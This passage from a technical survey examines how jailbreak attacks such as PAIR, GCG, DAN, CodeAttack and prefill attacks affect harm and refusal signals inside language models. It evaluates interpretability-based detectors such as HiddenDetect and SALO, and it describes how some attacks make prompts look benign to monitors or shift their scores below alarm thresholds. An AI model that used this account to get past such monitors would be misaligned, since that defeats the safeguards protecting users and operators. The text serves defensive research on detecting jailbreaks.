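The same applies to prefill attacks, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a linear probe's harm readings were between 0.91 and 0.98 on prompts where a prefill had turned refusal into compliance, as high as on prompts that the model refused. The prefill comes after the prompt, so it couldn't have changed these readings. A monitor of the prompt is therefore immune to prefill attacks, but not to attacks that change the prompt.

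Zhao and colleagues applied their harm and refusal scores to jailbreaks. Some persuasive rewordings made harmful requests score as harmless. Other methods suppressed the refusal score but in some cases left the harm score positive.

*HARC* found a different pattern for each of three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 27. DAN, which assigns the model a persona, suppressed the refusal signal but kept the harm signal, as the argument predicts. With PAIR, in which one language model rewrites requests to another, the harm signal turned negative and the refusal signal was active. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code, suppressed both signals and left the prompts close to benign ones.

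The PAIR result conflicts with both the second and third premises. The way the harm direction was computed may partly explain this. The harmful prompts came from a list of harmful instructions and the harmless ones from a collection of ordinary conversations, so the direction could include a difference in style, and PAIR and CodeAttack both change the style of a request. Even so, a monitor that used this direction would miss these attacks.

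### Probes and components in JailbreakLens

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined how jailbreaks appear at different depths, using seven attack methods on five Llama and Vicuna chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For training data, GPT-4 rewrote each harmful prompt as a similar safe one, for example by asking how to protect personal information instead of how to steal it. The researchers then trained three types of probe on the last prompt token at each layer. In Llama 2 7B, all three approached 99% accuracy at around layer 10.

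These probes classified most successful jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers. In the last ten layers of Llama 2 7B, attacks that embed the request in fiction, code or another task still looked safe, but those from PAIR and another method, AutoDAN, looked harmful. This is the reverse of what the argument predicts. A monitor could have caught the PAIR and AutoDAN prompts in the later layers but would have missed them in the early ones.

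The early readings may reflect the probes more than the model. The probes had not reached their full accuracy in those layers, and their training data contained no jailbreaks. Because the probes could only label prompts safe or harmful, "safe" could mean that a jailbreak didn't resemble the plain harmful prompts in the training data. The classifiers in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, which had a separate class for jailbreaks, identified them by the sixth layer. Both results can be right if jailbreaks look unusual in early layers without looking harmful.

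He and colleagues also used the logit lens to read individual components. Instead of decoding a whole hidden state, they decoded the vector that a single MLP or attention head adds to the residual stream. (An attention module contains several heads, which work in parallel.) If $c(x)$ is the vector that a component adds for prompt $x$, and $u_w$ is the row of the unembedding for the word $w$, its refusal score in Llama 2 7B is

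$$\mathrm{rs}(x) = u_{\text{Sorry}}^\top c(x) - u_{\text{Sure}}^\top c(x).$$

One head in layer 21 contributed most to refusals. Its output decoded to words such as "sorry" for harmful prompts and to greetings such as "Hello" for safe ones. A head in layer 26 contributed most to compliance, and its output for safe prompts decoded to words such as "Introduction". Vicuna 7B had its main refusal and compliance heads in the same places.

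The score measures only each component's direct contribution to these two words. It omits the effect of an earlier component that causes a later one to promote "Sorry", so the method favours late layers.

The table shows how active the two heads were in Llama 2 7B. For the refusal head, 1 is its activity on plain harmful requests, and for the compliance head, 1 is its activity on harmless requests.

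| Prompt | General approach | Refusal head | Compliance head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | None | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | None | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | Fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzzer | Automatically varied templates | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| ReNeLLM | Rewording within another task | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon | Code | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| AutoDAN | Automatically varied prompts | 0.76 | 0.02 |
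| GCG | Optimized string of tokens | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | Rewriting by a language model | 1.00 | 0.98 |

In He et al.'s measurements, the refusal head was as active under GCG and PAIR as on plain harmful requests, and only the compliance head changed. In Vicuna 7B, the refusal head also stayed at full strength under ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that all seven attacks suppress refusal and strengthen compliance. A jailbreak may therefore succeed by outweighing the refusal signal instead of weakening it.

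The logit lens readings of whole hidden states suggest the same. For one GCG prompt, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the top five tokens, with "Sure" well ahead in the last few layers. For one PAIR prompt, refusal words stayed highly probable from the middle layers to the final one. A monitor that looks for refusal words could catch both prompts but would miss the DeepInception and ReNeLLM examples, whose readings contained no refusal words at any decoded layer.

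Across the five models, the probability that the probes assigned to a jailbreak being safe correlated with the change in the two heads, with coefficients between 0.64 and 0.79. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because He and colleagues chose the words for the refusal score by decoding the probes' directions at the final layer, so the two measurements were likely to agree to some extent.

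### Refusal and compliance over time

Some jailbreaks succeed only after the reply has begun. He et al. found replies that opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. Readings from any layer at the end of the prompt cannot show this change from refusing to answering.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tracked refusal and compliance from one generated token to the next. They used only the logits from the final layer, so their measurements form a series over time, whereas a lens's prediction trajectory is a series over depth. At each step $t$ they computed

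$$S_t = \mu_{\text{comply}}(t) - \mu_{\text{refuse}}(t).$$

Here $\mu_{\text{comply}}$ is the average of the ten highest logits among tokens from a list of compliant expressions, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and $\mu_{\text{refuse}}$ is the same for a list of refusal expressions. A positive $S_t$ indicates a leaning towards compliance. $S_0$ is the value at the end of the prompt, and $\bar{S}$ is the average of $S_t$ over the reply.

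They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B against GCG, DeepInception and a method that spreads the attack over several turns of conversation. Each of the 12 combinations had 60 harmful requests. To compare combinations, they rescaled $S_0$ and $\bar{S}$ as

$$\mathrm{RP}(M) = \frac{M_{\text{success}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}{M_{\text{benign}} - M_{\text{harmful}}},$$

where $M$ stands for either quantity. $M_{\text{success}}$ is its average over successful attacks, $M_{\text{harmful}}$ its average over all the harmful requests, and $M_{\text{benign}}$ its average over harmless requests in the same attack format. A value of 0 means that successful attacks looked like the average attack, and 1 means that they looked like harmless requests. Each combination thus has two coordinates, one for the end of the prompt and one for the reply.

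DeepInception succeeded about equally often on Llama (55.0%) and Qwen (58.3%), but its coordinates were (0.35, 0.84) on Llama and (0.14, 0.31) on Qwen. During the reply, successful attacks moved most of the way towards harmless requests on Llama, but less than a third of the way on Qwen. The two points are 0.57 apart, which was also the median distance for the nine pairs of combinations whose success rates were within five percentage points of each other.

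These distances are imprecise. The 95% interval for the Llama and Qwen pair runs from 0.24 to 1.03, and a permutation test could not distinguish the Qwen point from (0, 0). DeepInception on Llama and GCG on Mistral were further apart, at a distance of 1.01, with success rates of 55.0% and 56.7%. But on Mistral, harmless requests in the GCG format leaned more towards refusal than harmful ones did, which makes the denominator for the reply negative and the reply's coordinate hard to interpret.

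The pattern is clearer in the unscaled scores. $\bar{S}$ was positive for 92% of successful attacks and 50% of failed ones. In 40% of failed attacks, the score leaned towards compliance at the end of the prompt and towards refusal over the reply. The same shift occurred in 8% of successful attacks. So refusal often appears only after the model starts writing, and in successful attacks it tends to come late or not at all. This fits the third premise if "later" refers to time.

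The average score over the first five tokens predicted whether an attack would succeed with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.68 for $S_0$ alone and 0.75 for a simple check for refusal keywords. These figures pool all 12 combinations, so they partly reflect differences between models and attacks. When the AUROC was calculated separately for each combination and then averaged, it was 0.72 for the five-token score and 0.70 for the keyword check. The score's main advantage may be that it is available after five tokens.

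Park and colleagues compared $S_t$ with a refusal direction computed halfway through each model's layers. They projected the hidden state at each step onto this direction and correlated the result with $S_t$ over the first few steps. A higher $S_t$ means compliance, so the correlation should be negative, and it was in 10 of the 12 combinations. The two exceptions were both on Qwen. Correlations were between −0.70 and −0.79 for the three attacks on Llama, but only between −0.14 and −0.46 for the other seven combinations with the expected sign.

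This comparison links the final logits to something inside the model, but it can't show that harm recognition survives a jailbreak. The direction came from harmful and harmless prompts, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that it may encode the difference in their content as well as refusal.

*HARC* measured harm and refusal separately over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Both signals were strong again for DAN and PAIR and moderate for CodeAttack, but the models still answered. For PAIR, harm thus became recognizable later in time than the argument assumes. The signal may partly reflect the harmful text the model had already written, which becomes part of its input. A monitor could still use the signal to interrupt the reply.

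### Evidence from interventions

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) tried to stop jailbreaks by skipping layers. For each layer, they condensed each prompt's hidden states into 20 numbers and trained a classifier on them to distinguish jailbreaks from benign prompts. For a new prompt, the model skipped every layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. A skipped layer adds nothing to the residual stream, so $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}$.

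In a test on 100 jailbreaks and 100 benign prompts, skipping the suspect layers left 78 of the jailbreaks without a harmful answer, and 94 of the benign prompts still received a normal one. When only attention components were skipped, the figures were 61 and 92.

The result doesn't show that the jailbreaks worked through the skipped layers. Kadali and Papalexakis counted a jailbreak as stopped if the output was cut off, repetitive or incoherent, and skipping several layers can damage a model's output in general. Their main results don't compare this with skipping the same number of random layers. Kadali and Papalexakis also don't report how many jailbreaks succeeded with every layer running, so some of the 78 might have failed anyway.

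The 94 normal answers don't rule out general damage either. The classifier chose the layers separately for each prompt, so a benign prompt that it classified correctly would have run through a nearly unchanged model. The difference between the two groups could therefore come mostly from the classifier's ability to tell them apart.

The experiment also used a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose ability to refuse had already been removed. This kept the model's own refusals from inflating the results, but it also means that the experiment cannot test whether jailbreaks suppress refusal. Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer where jailbreaks are easy to distinguish does not necessarily cause the jailbreak. Their result is stronger evidence that a detector can trigger a disruption than that it identifies the mechanism of the attack.

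*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tests the mechanism more directly, though on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Under a prefill attack, adding the harm direction to the hidden states throughout the reply restored refusal in 41% of 100 cases. Adding it only in the first half of the reply restored refusal in 42%, while adding it only in the second half restored 6%, even at double strength. Injecting the model's own refusing state raised refusal to 74% on held-out prompts. In this model, then, a harm signal can still cause refusal under attack if it is present early enough in the reply.

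Chowdhury and colleagues ran the same harmful request with and without one part of a roleplay wrapper, such as the scenario. They then copied the hidden states at the tokens that introduce the reply from one run to the other. In a second intervention, they added the average difference in hidden states between the two versions. Reversing selected changes with these interventions restored refusal. A part that had little effect alone could have a considerable effect when other parts were present, so testing each part in isolation would have missed some of the causes.

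The weakness of the replacement experiment in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* was that it replaced a harmful request with a harmless one. Copying states between these two runs avoids that problem because both contain the same request. The copied states may still differ in other ways, such as whether the model is about to speak in character. But the result shows that the wrapper's changes to the states at the start of the reply contribute to compliance, which supports the third premise for roleplay jailbreaks.

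### Recognizing the format instead of the harm

A classifier trained to distinguish jailbreaks from benign prompts may not need any information about harm. Most jailbreaks in Kadali and Papalexakis's data had conspicuous features, such as assigned personas and instructions to ignore safety rules. The classifiers also worked on base models and on Mamba, which has a different architecture. Kadali and Papalexakis interpret this consistency as a sign that adversarial intent leaves a stable trace, but one would expect the same consistency if the classifiers recognized a type of text. Such a detector would flag a reader who asks the retired detective about opening hours and might miss one who plainly asks for the murderer's name.

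Park and colleagues encountered this problem when they turned their score into a rule for stopping replies. The rule replaced a reply with a refusal unless the score was negative (leaning towards refusal) at some point in the first five tokens. It reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.6% to 13.1%, but it also stopped 46.0% of harmless requests written in an attack format. It stopped no plain benign requests, so the replies to those requests must all have had a negative score within the first five tokens. This is surprising, because a helpful answer shouldn't lean towards refusal, and it means that a negative score doesn't always indicate a refusal.

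Chowdhury and colleagues compared harmful and harmless requests in the same wrapper, which largely answers the objection about format. A monitor can't make that comparison because it scores one prompt at a time, without a harmless counterpart. Suppose a probe gives plain harmful requests a score of 5 and plain harmless ones a score of 1, and the monitor raises an alarm above 3. If a wrapper lowers every score by 3, harmful requests score 2 and harmless ones −2. The difference is still 4, but the monitor misses every harmful request because their scores are now below the threshold.

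A shift of this kind could also explain why the early probes in *JailbreakLens* classified most jailbreaks as safe. Calibrating the monitor on harmful and harmless requests in many wrappers would help with familiar formats, but it would not recover the harm signal from attacks such as CodeAttack, where even the prompt's hidden states look nearly benign.

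## Detecting jailbreaks from refusal signals in the middle layers

A detector has to reduce the signals inside a model to one number per prompt. Its designers must decide what counts as refusal, how to score it at each layer, which layers to read, how to combine the scores and what threshold should raise an alarm. Two papers take very different approaches. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) scores a list of words at the last position of the prompt with a variant of the logit lens. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network called SALO on hidden states from many layers and tokens.

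### Scoring refusal words

HiddenDetect is for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Jiang and colleagues built a list of refusal words, starting with the most frequent ones, such as "sorry", in a model's replies to harmful prompts with images. They then applied the unembedding to the last position's hidden state at every layer and added any of the five highest-scoring tokens that seemed related to refusal. They repeated this until few new words turned up.

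The final list of 20 tokens includes refusal words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", but many of the tokens, such as "criminal", "deadly" and "illegal", aren't refusal words. The list omits "cannot" and "unable", which Jiang and colleagues give as examples of frequent refusal words. The detector therefore measures a mixture of refusal wording and harm recognition.

That may help, because a list of only refusal words would fail on a model like the one Yeo and colleagues trained to state the user's intention first. Zhao and colleagues built a guard from their harm signal alone. They report that it is competitive with a separately trained guard model, and especially good on persuasive jailbreaks and harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses.

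HiddenDetect turns its list into a refusal vector $r$, which has one entry per vocabulary token: 1 for the 20 listed tokens and 0 for all others. A hidden state has only a few thousand entries, so the detector must first project it into the vocabulary. The score at layer $\ell$ is the cosine similarity between the resulting logits $z_\ell$ and the refusal vector:

$$z_\ell = W_U h_\ell, \qquad F_\ell = \cos(z_\ell, r) = \frac{\sum_{v \in R} z_{\ell,v}}{\sqrt{|R|}\;\|z_\ell\|},$$

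where $R$ is the set of listed tokens. In other words, the score is the sum of the refusal logits relative to the overall size of the logits. Unlike the logit lens, this formula has no normalization step and no softmax.

In the invented three-token model, suppose that "cannot" is the only listed word. The middle layer's logits of 0.5 for "Sure", 2.0 for "cannot" and 0 for "the" give a score of $2.0/\sqrt{0.25 + 4} = 0.97$. The final layer's logits of 3.0, 1.0 and 0 give 0.32. Because the score skips the softmax, adding 1 to every middle-layer logit would lower it from 0.97 to 0.86, even though the model's predictions would stay the same. Scores in a real model are much smaller, because the list covers only 20 of tens of thousands of tokens. Those in Jiang and colleagues' illustration range from about −0.002 to 0.020.

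### Choosing and combining layers

To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues ran six unsafe and six safe prompts through the model. At each layer, they subtracted the average safe score from the average unsafe one:

$$F'_\ell = F^{\text{unsafe}}_\ell - F^{\text{safe}}_\ell.$$

This difference tended to grow in the middle layers and shrink towards the end. HiddenDetect finds the first and last layers where the difference is larger than at the final layer, and uses those two and every layer between them. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has 32 layers, these were layers 16 to 29, so "middle" here means most of the upper half. Several of the six unsafe prompts were image jailbreaks similar in kind to those in the test sets, which may have helped HiddenDetect detect them.

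The detector combines the scores by the trapezoidal rule, which adds up the averages of neighbouring layers:

$$s = \sum_{\ell=a}^{b-1} \frac{F_\ell + F_{\ell+1}}{2},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the first and last chosen layers. If $s$ exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the prompt.

For example, suppose the library's chatbot has six layers. One reader asks it to play the retired detective and name the murderer, and another asks it about opening hours while it plays the same role. The scores are invented.

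| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe minus average safe | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| "Who is the murderer?" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| "When do you open?" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Both prompts have a value of 0.02 at the final layer, so no threshold there can separate them. At layers 3, 4 and 5, the average difference exceeds its final value of 0.02. Over those layers, the murderer question scores 0.060 + 0.055 = 0.115 and the question about opening hours scores 0.015 + 0.020 = 0.035. A threshold of 0.07 flags only the murderer question.

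Jiang and colleagues similarly found that in LLaVA, image jailbreaks and ordinary image questions were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24. At the final layer, many of the jailbreaks had lower refusal scores than the ordinary questions.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the chosen layers affect refusal. When they scaled up the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 10%, the model rejected 47 harmless but alarming-sounding queries, up from 33. This suggests that the layers contribute to refusal, but they don't report scaling other layers for comparison.

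### HiddenDetect on text and images

Jiang and colleagues tested three vision-language models on two text-only datasets and two datasets with images. XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Most of the safe prompts are hard negatives, which are benign inputs worded like unsafe ones. FigTxt contains text jailbreaks. MM-SafetyBench and FigImg contain jailbreaks that use images, and their benign examples are ordinary questions about images.

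GradSafe was the best of the other detectors in the main comparison. It examines the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive its loss is to its weights. The figures are AUROCs.

| Model | Detector | XSTest | FigTxt | MM-SafetyBench | FigImg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | HiddenDetect | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 |
| LLaVA | GradSafe | 0.714 | 0.831 | 0.889 | 0.760 |
| CogVLM | HiddenDetect | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 |
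| CogVLM | GradSafe | 0.678 | 0.809 | 0.872 | 0.744 |
| Qwen-VL | HiddenDetect | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 |
| Qwen-VL | GradSafe | 0.617 | 0.762 | 0.812 | 0.692 |

HiddenDetect also outperformed GPT-4V, a large commercial model used as a judge, averaging 0.922 on LLaVA's prompts against GPT-4V's 0.752. The comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, a probe trained on the same hidden states, so it shows that the hidden states contain useful information but not that refusal words are the best way to extract it.

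In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) retested HiddenDetect on five other attacks while developing a competing detector. HiddenDetect's AUROC ranged from 0.337 to 0.998. On the MML attack, it was below chance for LLaVA (0.453) and Qwen2.5-VL (0.337) but reached 0.913 for CogVLM.

The choice of benign questions mattered nearly as much. When Liang and colleagues used a different set with the same attacks, HiddenDetect's average fell from 0.941 to 0.820 on CogVLM and rose from 0.676 to 0.816 on Qwen2.5-VL. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found that HiddenDetect's results varied widely across attacks at low false-positive rates.

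### Later refusal signals with images

Jiang and colleagues found that plain harmful requests produced strong refusal scores, whether they came as text alone or with a matching image. Jailbreaks lowered the scores and moved their peak to later layers, and the peak came even later when the jailbreak included a generated image.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the extra delay to combining the image with the text. They also report that attacks with later peaks succeeded more often, though the comparison covers only four query types and they give no correlation coefficient.

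In contrast, Liang and colleagues found that harm could be detected in earlier layers when prompts contained images. Their linear classifiers separated safe from unsafe image prompts with over 90% accuracy by the fourth layer, compared with what they describe as the usual figure of about the tenth layer for text-only models. The two results are compatible if the model represents harm in early layers but refusal words appear only in later ones. However, as with the early classifiers of Zhou and colleagues, the safe and unsafe training prompts came from different sources, which may explain some of the accuracy. Either way, a detector of refusal words that uses layers chosen on plain text may miss the layers where the signal peaks for image jailbreaks.

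### Why SALO reads more than the last position

HiddenDetect reads only the last position of the prompt. Hu and colleagues suspected that the refusal signal might be stronger at other positions. They tested this with pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "Who is the murderer?" and "Who is the author?" They copied the hidden states at one token, over three neighbouring layers, from the run on the harmful prompt into the run on the harmless one. If the chatbot then refused to name the author, the copied states were enough to cause a refusal.

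Across 40 pairs, copying the harmful word's states caused refusals from the early layers onwards, as expected, since this is nearly the same as changing the word. At the next token (the question mark in the example), copying had little effect in the early layers and the most in the middle layers. At later tokens, the effect weakened and shifted towards deeper layers, then partly recovered at the last token. In Llama-3.2-3B, copying at the token after the harmful word caused refusals in more than 60% of cases at the best layer, compared with about 30% at the last token. Hu and colleagues call this sparse pattern the refusal trajectory.

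The name may be too strong, because the copied states could contain only the idea of a murderer, which later layers turn into a refusal. The experiment can't distinguish this from a refusal already present at the question mark.

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the smallest changes to hidden states that make a model refuse. In the middle layers, the search mostly selected tokens after the instruction, but sometimes punctuation inside it. The end of the prompt may therefore matter more than the 40 pairs suggest, but a detector that reads only the last token will still miss some of the signal.

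### How SALO computes its score

SALO uses the raw hidden states of every prompt token over a range of layers, rather than a lens or a list of words. Hu and colleagues call this range the region of interest and chose it based on where copying had the most effect. It covers layers 10 to 20 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, and 5 to 15 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Small learned filters slide over this grid of layers and tokens. Each filter covers three neighbouring layers and two, three or five neighbouring tokens, and its output is high wherever its pattern occurs. SALO keeps only the highest output of each filter and combines these maxima. Leaving out a normalization step, the score is

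$$v_k = \max_{\ell,t}\, \max\big(0,\ (K_k * H)_{\ell,t}\big), \qquad s = \sigma\Big(\sum_k a_k v_k + b\Big),$$

where $H$ is the grid of hidden states, $K_k$ is the $k$-th filter, $*$ denotes sliding it over the grid, $a_k$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a value between 0 and 1.

Taking the maximum suits a signal that appears at only a few positions. It also gives some protection against text added after a request, because that text can't lower a maximum found at the request itself. The added text can still lower the overall score if it raises the output of a filter with a negative weight.

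Hu and colleagues trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts labelled malicious or benign, after removing prompts marked as jailbreaks and those longer than 400 tokens. Any ability to detect jailbreaks therefore had to generalize from ordinary harmful requests.

### Detection at a fixed threshold

Hu and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 10% of the safe prompts in XSTest (about 25) and used that threshold for all the attacks. They expect far fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic, but they report false alarms only for XSTest. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts flagged at this threshold, with the AUROC on XSTest in the last column.

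| Model | Detector | Plain harmful | Prefill | GCG | AutoDAN | XSTest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Linear probe | 99.0 | 96.5 | 82.9 | 99.2 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 88.3 | 98.8 | 0.946 |
| Mistral 7B | Linear probe | 98.7 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 32.0 | 0.970 |
| Mistral 7B | SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 0.932 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Linear probe | 93.4 | 87.3 | 64.2 | 98.8 | 0.949 |
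| Llama-3.1-8B | SALO | 98.3 | 98.8 | 85.4 | 100.0 | 0.948 |

The linear probe comes close to SALO on Qwen, but on Mistral SALO is far better against jailbreaks, even though the probe has the higher AUROC on XSTest. A good AUROC on plain requests is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will do on jailbreaks. The paper's text gives SALO's lead over the probe against GCG on Mistral as up to 75%, but its table shows a lead of 25.5 percentage points.

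These rates cover all attack prompts, including those that failed. Without a detector, Llama resisted 88.3% of the GCG prompts, more than the 85.4% that SALO flagged, so the prompts SALO missed could include most of the attacks that worked. The AutoDAN result on Mistral is more convincing, because Mistral resisted only 3.2% of those prompts and SALO flagged 98.8%. Hu and colleagues also tested SALO against attacks optimized to evade it and discuss encoded requests as a weak point.

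Hu and colleagues built a simpler detector to show that the last position is inadequate. It projects the last token's hidden states onto the average difference between unsafe and benign prompts. On Llama, it flagged 0.4% of GCG prompts, but it also flagged only 13.3% of plain harmful requests, even though Llama refuses nearly all of them. The detector's threshold evidently didn't transfer from XSTest to these requests, so its failure on GCG can't be attributed entirely to the attack weakening the signal at the last token.

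### Data, access and computation

| | HiddenDetect | SALO |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Harmful prompts for the word list, and 12 prompts to choose layers | About 5,500 prompts, and prompt pairs to choose layers |
| Input | Last prompt position | Every prompt token |
| Trained parameters | None | Fewer than 20 million |
| Access to the model | Hidden states and unembedding | Hidden states |

Both methods need access to the model's internal values (white-box access), so a customer who only receives text from a commercial model can't run them. Both also need benign prompts to set the threshold. Jiang and colleagues call HiddenDetect training-free, and it doesn't update any weights, but people still had to choose the words and label the examples.

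Neither method computes gradients when it scores a prompt. For a seven-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, applying the unembedding at 14 layers takes about 1.8 billion multiplications, roughly a quarter of the computation the model needs to process one token. Liang and colleagues measured between 0.39 and 0.86 seconds per input for HiddenDetect, compared with 15 to 21 seconds for a detector that uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

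Both detectors can run before the reply begins. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues) reports that hidden states carry stronger and more stable signs of risk while the model is writing its reply.

### One layer or several

In the invented library example, layer 4 alone would have separated the two prompts just as well as the combined score. Combining several layers helps when the signal moves to a different layer. Suppose a reader sends the murderer question as a picture, and the scores at layers 3, 4 and 5 are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.08. A threshold of 0.045 at layer 4 catches the original question but misses the picture. The combined score still catches the picture, because 0.025 + 0.055 = 0.080 is above the threshold of 0.07.

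Adding more layers can also make detection worse, because layers without a signal contribute noise. On FigImg, HiddenDetect's AUROC was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502 with only the layers outside the chosen range. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the combined score with the best single layer, so their results are better evidence for choosing layers carefully than for adding them up.

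For SALO, the exact range of layers mattered little as long as it was wide enough. On Qwen, shifting the range by two layers in either direction changed the AUROC on XSTest by less than 0.01, while narrowing it to layers 10 to 15 reduced the AUROC from 0.946 to 0.860. Filters that covered one layer and one token at a time did nearly as well as the full set on Llama, except on GCG, where detection fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Replacing the maximum with an average had a much larger effect, reducing detection of AutoDAN from 100% to zero.

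How a detector combines layers may matter more than how many it uses. Liang and colleagues trained one linear classifier per layer on 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, then trained a second network on safe prompts only, to learn which patterns of scores across layers are normal. This learned combination had an average AUROC of 0.9999 for all three models, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for a rule that flagged a prompt if any layer's score exceeded its threshold. With the other set of benign questions, the learned combination's average fell to between 0.968 and 0.982.

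## Detecting harmful prompts from uncertainty in the middle layers

HiddenDetect needs a list of refusal words, and SALO needs thousands of labelled prompts. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) tried to do without either. They measure only how uncertain a lens's predictions are at each token of the prompt, ignoring which tokens it ranks highest. They hypothesize that this uncertainty follows a different trend along a harmful prompt than along a benign one. The resulting score separates harmful prompts from some benign prompts very well but does worse than chance with others, and prompt length may explain much of both results.

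### Entropy at each token

Entropy measures how widely a set of predictions is spread:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log p(v).$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. With natural logarithms, the maximum for three tokens is 1.10. In the invented three-token model, the middle layer's probabilities of 74%, 16% and 10% have an entropy of 0.75, and the final layer's 84%, 11% and 4% have an entropy of 0.52.

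Nikolenko and colleagues apply the logit lens to every token of the prompt, so at most positions the predictions are about the next word of the prompt, not the reply. Suppose a reader is asking the library's chatbot a question. After "Who is the", the question could continue in many ways, so the entropy should be high. After "Who is the murderer", a question mark is likely, so the entropy should be lower.

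They do this at eight evenly spaced layers, including the first and the last. At each layer, a prompt of $T$ tokens yields $n = T - 1$ entropies, $H_1$ to $H_n$, which they call a trace. Unlike a prediction trajectory, which runs through the layers, a trace runs along the prompt at one layer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) follows a harm signal through the layers. The signal's average rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32 for harmful prompts and stayed near zero for benign ones.

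### Measuring the trend

Kendall's tau compares every pair of positions in the trace and asks whether the later entropy is higher or lower:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sgn}(H_j - H_i),$$

where $\mathrm{sgn}$ is 1 for a rise, −1 for a fall and 0 for a tie. Tau is 1 if the entropy always rises and −1 if it always falls. Monotonicity compares only neighbouring positions. It is the fraction of steps that go in the direction $d$ that is typical of harmful prompts in that model, with $d = -1$ for falling and $d = 1$ for rising entropy:

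$$\mathrm{mono} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\mathbf{1}\big[d\,(H_{i+1}-H_i) > 0\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

An invented entropy trace of 5.0, 4.2, 4.6, 3.9 and 3.1 has ten pairs of positions. Entropy falls in nine of them and rises only from 4.2 to 4.6, so tau is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. Three of the four steps go down, so downward monotonicity is 0.75. Reversing the trace changes tau to 0.8 and downward monotonicity to 0.25 but leaves the average at 4.16, so a detector that used only average entropy could not distinguish the two traces.

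Nikolenko and colleagues used each such number directly as a detection score. The method needs no extra run of the model, but decoding adds computation. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, decoding one layer at every position increases the computation for the prompt by about 7%, and decoding all eight layers increases it by about half.

### Results with ordinary benign prompts

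The harmful prompts came from the benchmarks AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The main benign prompts came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary requests to an assistant, and from the benign part of WildJailbreak, a dataset for training and testing models against jailbreaks. Each comparison used equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. The table gives the AUROC of monotonicity at about 69% of each model's depth, which was the best position on average across the three models.

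| Benign prompts | Harmful prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | AdvBench | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.741 |
| UltraChat | HarmBench | 0.956 | 0.928 | 0.725 |
| UltraChat | StrongREJECT | 0.790 | 0.797 | 0.704 |
| WildJailbreak | AdvBench | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.803 |
| WildJailbreak | HarmBench | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.780 |
| WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | 0.936 | 0.981 | 0.801 |
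| Average | | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |

Kendall's tau was less accurate on Llama and Qwen3 but more consistent across models, with averages of 0.798 on Llama, 0.752 on Qwen3 and 0.796 on Gemma. Its weakest result, on Qwen3 for UltraChat against StrongREJECT, was 0.541, which is close to chance.

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the trend in entropy matters more than its level. At the same depth, with UltraChat and AdvBench, the average entropy of a prompt had an AUROC of 0.889 on Qwen3, but only 0.669 on Llama and 0.617 on Gemma. The AUROC of tau stayed between 0.793 and 0.826.

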